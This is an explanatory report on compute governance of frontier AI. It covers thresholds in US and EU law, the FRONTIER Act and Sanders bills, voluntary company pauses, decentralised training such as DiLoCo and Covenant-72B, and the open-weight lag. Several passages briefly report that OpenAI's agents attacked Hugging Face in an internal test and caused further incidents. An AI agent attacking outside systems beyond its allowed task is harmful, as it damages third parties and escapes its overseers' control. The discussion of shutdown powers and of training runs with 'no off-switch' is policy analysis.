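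A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote. That share may have changed since, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown, reaching $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. The buyers are few as well. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

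*Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon unveiled an AI chip at the start of December, so Nvidia may face more competition. New chip designers wouldn't much weaken a regulator's position as long as they all depended on TSMC and ASML.

Concentration also gives the companies power over the regulator. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore that Commerce Department agents had investigated for months on suspicion of smuggling chips. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Whether or not Nvidia affected that case, a government that relies on one supplier to enforce its rules has to worry about that supplier's influence.

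Most safety law covers products in use, and Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to do so too. They argue that it also has to cover development, because running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, no one can find every copy. The harm may also spread far beyond the computer running the model, for instance if someone uses the model to design a virus and shares the design.

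Sastry and colleagues don't claim that governing compute is enough. Some small specialised models may be dangerous, and developers may learn to spread training over many sites. Controls on compute could also invade people's privacy or concentrate too much power, so they would exempt small-scale computing. Several of them worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in how governments regulate compute, its main input. However, the controls they propose would fall most heavily on companies like OpenAI.

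### Compute thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are mostly oversight, but since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and make them restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers give the Commission some control over sales in Europe, but it can't prevent an American company from training a model in Texas.

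Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework, a written plan for recognising and managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework, and no official can refuse it permission to train or release a model.

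New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now much like California's law, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of fifteen days. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and KPMG's comparison of the three laws shows that it also requires developers to report critical incidents. All three states monitor frontier development but let developers decide what to build. The laws may still affect that decision, because a company that has to publish its safety plan will probably want a respectable one.

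These laws depend on companies to say how much compute they used. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent way to check. A cloud provider's billing records would show if a customer had rented far more compute than it declared, but they wouldn't help with a company that owns its data centres, as the largest developers increasingly do. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, although the owner may be able to tamper with the count. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter inside the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common, which would be the early 2030s at the earliest.

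A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run in 20 months will use about ten times as much compute as the largest run today. A threshold that only today's largest run crosses would then cover many more models, including some no longer at the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may also eventually need less compute than the threshold and so fall outside the law.

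### The FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 show how far apart supporters of federal regulation are. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. The act adds outside verification and an emergency power to stop a model.

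The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
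- A developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

The middle tier would cover a well-funded laboratory that had only just begun to sell anything, which California's $500 million revenue test would miss.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to do that calculation with much precision. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes its division of labour. Competing specialists would assess the companies, while the Commerce Department would set licensing standards and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent.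 This partly answers Hayek's objection, since no single office would have to know everything. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so their main incentive to judge honestly would be the fear of losing their licence.

The emergency power would apply if a model presented an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect without warning if there was no time to give any, and would lapse after 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and justify the order. A final order would last 90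 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after re-examining the facts. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a company couldn't avoid an order by renaming the model.

Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, worried that because it would override state laws like California's, no one could enforce the law if the official in charge didn't want to. This seems too strong, because state attorneys general could sue over breaches of the reporting and verification duties, although they would be enforcing federal standards that the same official had written. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a better objection, that officials could increase the compute threshold but never lower it. If training became so efficient that a dangerous model needed only 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have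 to pass another law.

The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by ability. In their summary, Sanders and Casar describe it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is so broad that a court might find it covers an existing product, since models on sale in 2026 already match people at many mental tasks. Developers also can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, whereas they can calculate the compute for a training run in advance.

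The bill's pause and licensing rules would partly make up for this, because they would apply before anyone knew whether a system was superintelligent. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government permission to develop or distribute the most advanced models. A new department could order a dangerous system to be taken offline, modified or disabled. Sanders had already introduced a simpler bill in the U.S. Senate in March, to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. An inspector could enforce that ban by looking at a building site, but it would not affect chips already running.

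| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger developers | Superintelligence, defined by ability, and other advanced AI |
| **Permission to train** | Not needed | Needed for the most advanced models, after an initial pause |
| **Power to stop AI** | One developer's models at a time, for 45 days and then renewable periods of 90 | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and orders against other dangerous systems |
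| **Heaviest penalties** | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and prosecution if wilful | 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company |
| **Type of power** | Oversight with an emergency stop | Central control |
| **Status in December 2026** | In committee, with a rewrite under way | In committee, with a new attempt planned for January |

Neither bill has come close to passing. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to advance in September with new language on containing AI systems. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*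 (2026). Lau and colleagues report that she also wants disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will try again in the new one. Democrats will then have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a Trump veto.

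### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for stronger oversight came from inside the companies. "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by their employees, asked for the means to slow AI development later. Common Dreams reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted a law requiring developers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could follow in real time. Academics, auditors and rival companies could look for signs of danger, so the scheme wouldn't depend on one well-informed regulator. This kind of oversight would let outsiders raise an alarm but not stop a run. Companies would probably object that their competitors would learn too much from the database.

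In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed to start by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. According to the Hindustan Times, every company would have to admit the evaluators and give them the same access as staff. Agreed limits on the speed of progress would follow. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because a company is unlikely to respect a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals do. Evaluators inside a company could also see a model during training, which AISI can't do from outside.

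Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for a law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Amodei wanted admitting evaluators to become compulsory because a company that lets them in voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave.

The companies went a little further on 30 November. Phillips reports that Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a revisable cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Altman and Brockman wanted the standards to apply to all developers, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. Their cap would therefore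 rise as safety methods improved, while Sanders wants a permanent one.

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An external auditor may well find real problems, as an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would. But a company that ignored its auditor under the accord would face only embarrassment, while under the bill it could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking its duties. The accord's advantage is speed, since it was signed 17 days after Amodei's essay and Congress has yet to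 pass anything.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the best evidence that frontier AI can be stopped comes from the companies that make it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026:

- After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards successful answers.) OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that it also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
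- In August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.
- In late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI paused training and much other work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
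- On 30 November, according to Phillips, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

Accelerationists who think AI progress can't be stopped have to explain these decisions. OpenAI's managers could halt a frontier training run because they controlled the chips, the weights and the staff, and nobody elsewhere could finish it. Both companies stopped even though they were racing competitors.

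But the pauses were brief. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 7% in two weeks and 23% in six. A delay that short might give engineers time to repair a security system, but it is hardly long enough for a legislature to pass a law or for researchers to solve a hard problem in AI safety.

The pauses were also partial. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run resumed. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei published his essay. Google, which had not joined the pauses, announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. One company's pause slows progress at the frontier only if its rivals also pause or are too far behind to catch up.

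Finally, the companies imposed the pauses on themselves, choosing what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop, since its agents were causing it legal and political trouble. Its decision doesn't show that it would obey a regulator who ordered a longer pause over a danger it didn't believe in.

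The US government may have gone further than this. Mowshowitz mentions in passing that American export controls temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released earlier in 2026. If so, officials took a frontier model out of use against its developer's commercial interest, which is better evidence that outsiders can control a developer than any voluntary pause. But Anthropic had already trained the model, and stopping a company from selling a product is easier than stopping its work inside its own data centre.

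## Whether training can leave the large data centres

A regulator can track frontier AI by watching a few large data centres only as long as developers need them to train frontier models. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train a model on machines that are far apart and rarely exchange data. If those methods worked for frontier models, the chips could be almost anywhere, and compute would be much harder to detect than Sastry and colleagues assume.

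### Why the chips normally sit side by side

The simplest way to divide a training run among thousands of chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of the text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how each weight should change. At every training step, the groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, which keeps the copies identical.

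The gradient contains one number for every weight, so each training step moves a huge amount of data, and the chips may have to wait for it to arrive. Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits a second. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for pooling computers over the public internet, gives a figure of hundreds of megabits a second for the links between those computers, about a thousandth as much.

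Distance also adds delay, because light travels through optical fibre at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and every piece of equipment on the way adds a little more. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that it was almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from Google DeepMind that lets each site work alone for long periods:

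1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. It works out how far each weight has moved since the start and sends those differences to the other sites.
4. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the starting weights and begin again.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 1.04, 1.10 and 1.16. The average change is 0.10, so in the simplest version every site restarts from 1.10. This differs slightly from ordinary training because, by its 500th step, each site is correcting a model that no other site has. The average of several separately trained models may be worse than one model trained on all the data together.

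Developers can also make each message smaller. They can round every number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest to add to a later message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that did both. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096. Those 64 numbers took 896 bits, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for each position. Sending the whole block at 32 bits a number would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

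### Five thousand years on a home connection

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen without any of these savings. Its example is a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The time for one update is:

2 × number of weights × bits per weight ÷ line speed

The 2 is there because averaging the gradients moves about twice their volume over each connection. With 32 bits per weight, one update takes about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

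Dividing that figure by the savings gives:

| What each site sends | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|
| Every update, at 32 bits per weight | About 5,000 years |
| One update every 500 steps, at 32 bits | About 10 years |
| One update every 500 steps, at 4 bits | About 15 months |
| One update every 500 steps, 146 times smaller | About 25 days |
| One update every 30 steps, 146 times smaller | About 14 months |

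This arithmetic covers only communication time, not the time the chips need for training, and a home computer couldn't hold a model of that size. Nobody has shown that taking 500 steps between exchanges and compressing updates 146-fold work well together in such a large model. The last row uses the settings of Covenant-72B, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Participants in that run also downloaded each other's updates, so each participant's traffic would increase with the size of the group.

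The savings also make the model worse. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to train an equally good model.

*Import AI 404* (Clark, 2025) relays more encouraging results from models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, in which DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication. With only one copy of the model, it also did better than data parallelism in almost every setting. The method itself therefore seems to help, and the loss in performance probably comes from adding more copies.

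### How far behind decentralised training is

Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't prevent decentralised training at the frontier. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls the communication problem in data parallelism "effectively solved".

Practical difficulties remain. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (October 2026) lists unreliable networks, firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. Contributors also come and go. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) simulated a network in which each machine trains one part of a small model. The model got sharply worse when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time. Epoch AI expects good engineering to overcome such problems.

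It is more doubtful that decentralised projects can gather enough chips. In December 2025, the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But they were growing much faster, at about twentyfold a year since 2020 compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

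A gap of exactly 1,000-fold would take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, presumably because it used less rounded figures. Either way, decentralised training would catch up in about 2031, but Epoch AI doubts that it will grow so fast for so long.

Epoch AI estimates how large a decentralised training network could get by comparing it with two earlier networks. One is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

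This is probably generous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that protein simulation and AI training are very different tasks, so the raw speed doesn't carry over directly. People may also be less willing to lend a computer to an AI start-up than to medical research.

Bitcoin pays its contributors, who have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. That equipment is useless for training AI, but Epoch AI points out that the same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would have been at the frontier in late 2025. Still, $30 billion is only about 4% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone.

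Taking the two comparisons together, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, which it says leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. That seems too long, because at twentyfold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. By then the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would have grown almost a hundredfold, and the Bitcoin-sized run would still be less than a tenth the size of a frontier run. Epoch AI's figures therefore give stronger grounds for its doubts than it acknowledges.

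### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI has since shown that strangers can train a fairly large model together. Its Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable equipment could join without asking permission. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and about 17 contributed to an average round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy nearly 95% of the time.

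Since anyone could join, the organisers needed protection against people who sent useless or copied work to collect the network's cryptocurrency reward. A checking program tested a sample of the updates on small pieces of text. It penalised participants whose updates helped more with random text than with the text they were supposed to use.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model, Covenant-72B, with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. They admit that the comparison isn't well controlled, because the models were trained on different data.

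But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model that was more than two and a half years old. By the usual rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Each participant was expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which ordinary computer owners don't have. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training of a larger model, with 100 billion weights, but this is the company's own claim, and the number of weights alone doesn't show how much compute the training used.

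Decentralised training could cause trouble for regulators well before it reaches the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If such runs kept growing twentyfold a year, one would cross that threshold around the spring of 2027, and California's, which is ten times higher, around the end of that year. A network with no more capacity than Folding@home could cross the EU threshold.

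### One company with many sites

Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates confuse distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates machines in several places, with decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute machines and nobody is in charge. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. The two kinds of training share much of their technology but pose different problems for a regulator.

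The largest companies already spread training over several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI used more than one data centre for GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a much larger example, with one model trained at 23 sites in the eastern United States, using 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would share their updates at every step, as in ordinary training, so they would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre instead of the internet. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

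Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it. More sites mean more permits, more complicated engineering and more connections that can fail. A company that built many sites would also be at a disadvantage if the next good training method needed a lot of communication between them.

Google DeepMind is making distributed training more practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), published in April, describes a version of the method in which each group of chips keeps working when another breaks down. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with ordinary training. In a simulation with frequent hardware failures,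 the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the ordinary method. The results show that the method works on these models, but they are far smaller than frontier models, and it may not work as well at the largest scale.

Distributed training by one company is not much harder to detect than training at a single site. The sites in Epoch AI's example would each draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, and a building project of that size would be hard to overlook. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, and the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across many locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and the firms that rent out computers already know which customers use a great deal of compute.

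Shutdown would also work much as it does now. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would go to the company, whose managers could stop all 23 sites as easily as OpenAI's managers stopped their training runs in 2026. But if the sites were in several countries, a single government might have direct power over only some of them.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) warns that developers might use distributed training to avoid thresholds, and recommends tightening the rules with measures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing. Larger runs would presumably lose more quality by avoiding thresholds this way, since the loss that Epoch AI describes increases with the number of sites.

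Reinforcement learning may make the dozen companies harder to watch. This stage of training rewards a model's answers, which separate machines can generate without contacting each other, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with contributions from more than 800 machines. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest that INTELLECT-2 was no better than the model Prime Intellect started from, though the researchers aren't sure that decentralisation was the reason. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the compute for frontier models, more of the work can happen outside large sites. Erdil told Transformer that researchers didn't yet understand this kind of training well.

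### Thousands of volunteers

A decentralised training run is much harder to stop. In the fully decentralised networks that some start-ups hope to build, a new machine could join without approval, and other machines would check its work. If one machine failed, the rest would reorganise and carry on, so an official who unplugged a contributor's computer would achieve almost nothing. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and report that people who work on decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution.

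The law would be similarly hard to apply. The AI Act's duties fall on a model's developer, and if thousands of people trained a model together with no company organising them, it isn't obvious who would have to carry them out.

In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training network, and the training of Covenant-72B wasn't fully decentralised either. Covenant AI organised the run and published the weights. Participants exchanged their updates through storage they rented from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator determined whose updates counted. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have approached Covenant AI or Cloudflare.

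The run also depended on a blockchain network called Bittensor, which may have had someone in charge. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control over a network that was decentralised only in name. Covenant AI also alleged that he had cut off payments to its projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power to do that. The reports don't establish who was right, but the dispute is a reason to check who can change a network's rules before concluding that nobody could shut it down.

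Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Hospitals or carmakers, for example, could help train a model on private records without handing the records to an AI company. A model owned by many people might also reduce the concentration of power that worries Buterin. But Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful method that a decentralised project invents and run it on far more chips. They therefore think export controls on chips will still matter.

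### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks attempts to govern AI start from a mistake about what AI is. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as a set of uses for computers, so varied and so hard to separate from computing in general that "AI governance" means nothing. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* examines five proposals for governing AI and finds that in practice they would require control over data, computing power, networks and software. He concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing".

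In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) responded by quoting Mueller's research, which argues that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The post also argues that American encryption controls served to protect the government's own ability to spy, which is some reason to expect that officials would misuse the powers needed to enforce a pause.

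Supporters of compute governance can reply that controlling frontier training doesn't require controlling all computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and only amounts of compute above a threshold. It leaves out ordinary processors and the graphics chips in home computers.

This is a good answer for rules about frontier training, but Mueller's argument is stronger if "governing AI" means governing everything people do with it. He would rather regulate particular applications, such as the use of AI in hiring, and regulating most of those doesn't require control over chips. But a rule about how customers may use a product wouldn't have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

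The reply to Mueller also depends on consumer chips staying unimportant. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether they could be used to break an agreement. At present they seem a long way from the frontier. Epoch AI mentions a volunteer run that trained a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a tenth as many as Covenant-72B. The run split the model between machines, so no contributor needed enough memory for all of it. Larger models suit this approach better, because the computing grows faster than the communication as a model gets wider. If the owners of gaming computers could one day train a frontier model together, a regulator who wanted to prevent it would have to watch those computers, and Mueller would be right about what governing AI requires.

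## Whether open weights and falling costs defeat control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space can download in a few hours what may have cost millions of dollars to train. Even if a particular model is never published, building or renting an equally capable one gets cheaper every year. Both trends undermine control over existing capabilities. Their effect on control over new ones depends on how far open models trail the frontier and whether the cost of training models falls as fast as the cost of running them.

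### What a developer gives up

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Every downloaded copy works without the developer's help.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, filter questions and answers, and ban abusive customers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that these measures need control over access, so nobody can apply them everywhere once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so that safeguard comes with the download, but anyone who can modify the weights may be able to undo it. A developer that later finds a flaw in its safeguards can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

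Many users want this same independence. AISI notes that they can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because no company can change or withdraw it.

A developer can cut off access to a closed model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and Fable was offline the same day. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing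 Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

So officials can withdraw a hosted frontier model within hours, even if its developer objects. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but done little about copies people already had.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. To calculate each day's lag, the researchers took that day's best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been clearly better.

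Epoch AI defined "clearly" in a way that favors open models. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If it had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI says its estimate may still be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies don't release all their best models.

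AISI measured only hacking ability. It tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including "The Last Ones". Through most of 2025 it had found that open models lagged by six to ten months, so they seem to have been catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag in October for the newer GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested these models.

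| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
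| CAISI's overall evaluation, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |

National Law Review says CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, a model about six months older. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, little more than four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

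How far open models lag depends a great deal on the skill. In July, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser.

All these figures describe models that the public can use. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that companies' unreleased models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening. danielms works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in directing regulators elsewhere. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* gives figures calculated from a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. From late February to late September, Anthropic's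 internal models averaged about five points above its public ones on the chart's capability index. This is good evidence of a gap, but an average can't show whether the gap grew. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping some new models for internal use only, which would widen the gap.

An open model's lag behind the true frontier has two parts:

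lag behind unreleased models = lag behind released models + time that companies hold models back

If open models stay four months behind released models, but companies start holding new models back for three months instead of one, open models' lag behind the companies' unreleased models rises from five months to seven. Epoch AI's figure of four months and danielms's claim that the gap is widening can therefore both be right.

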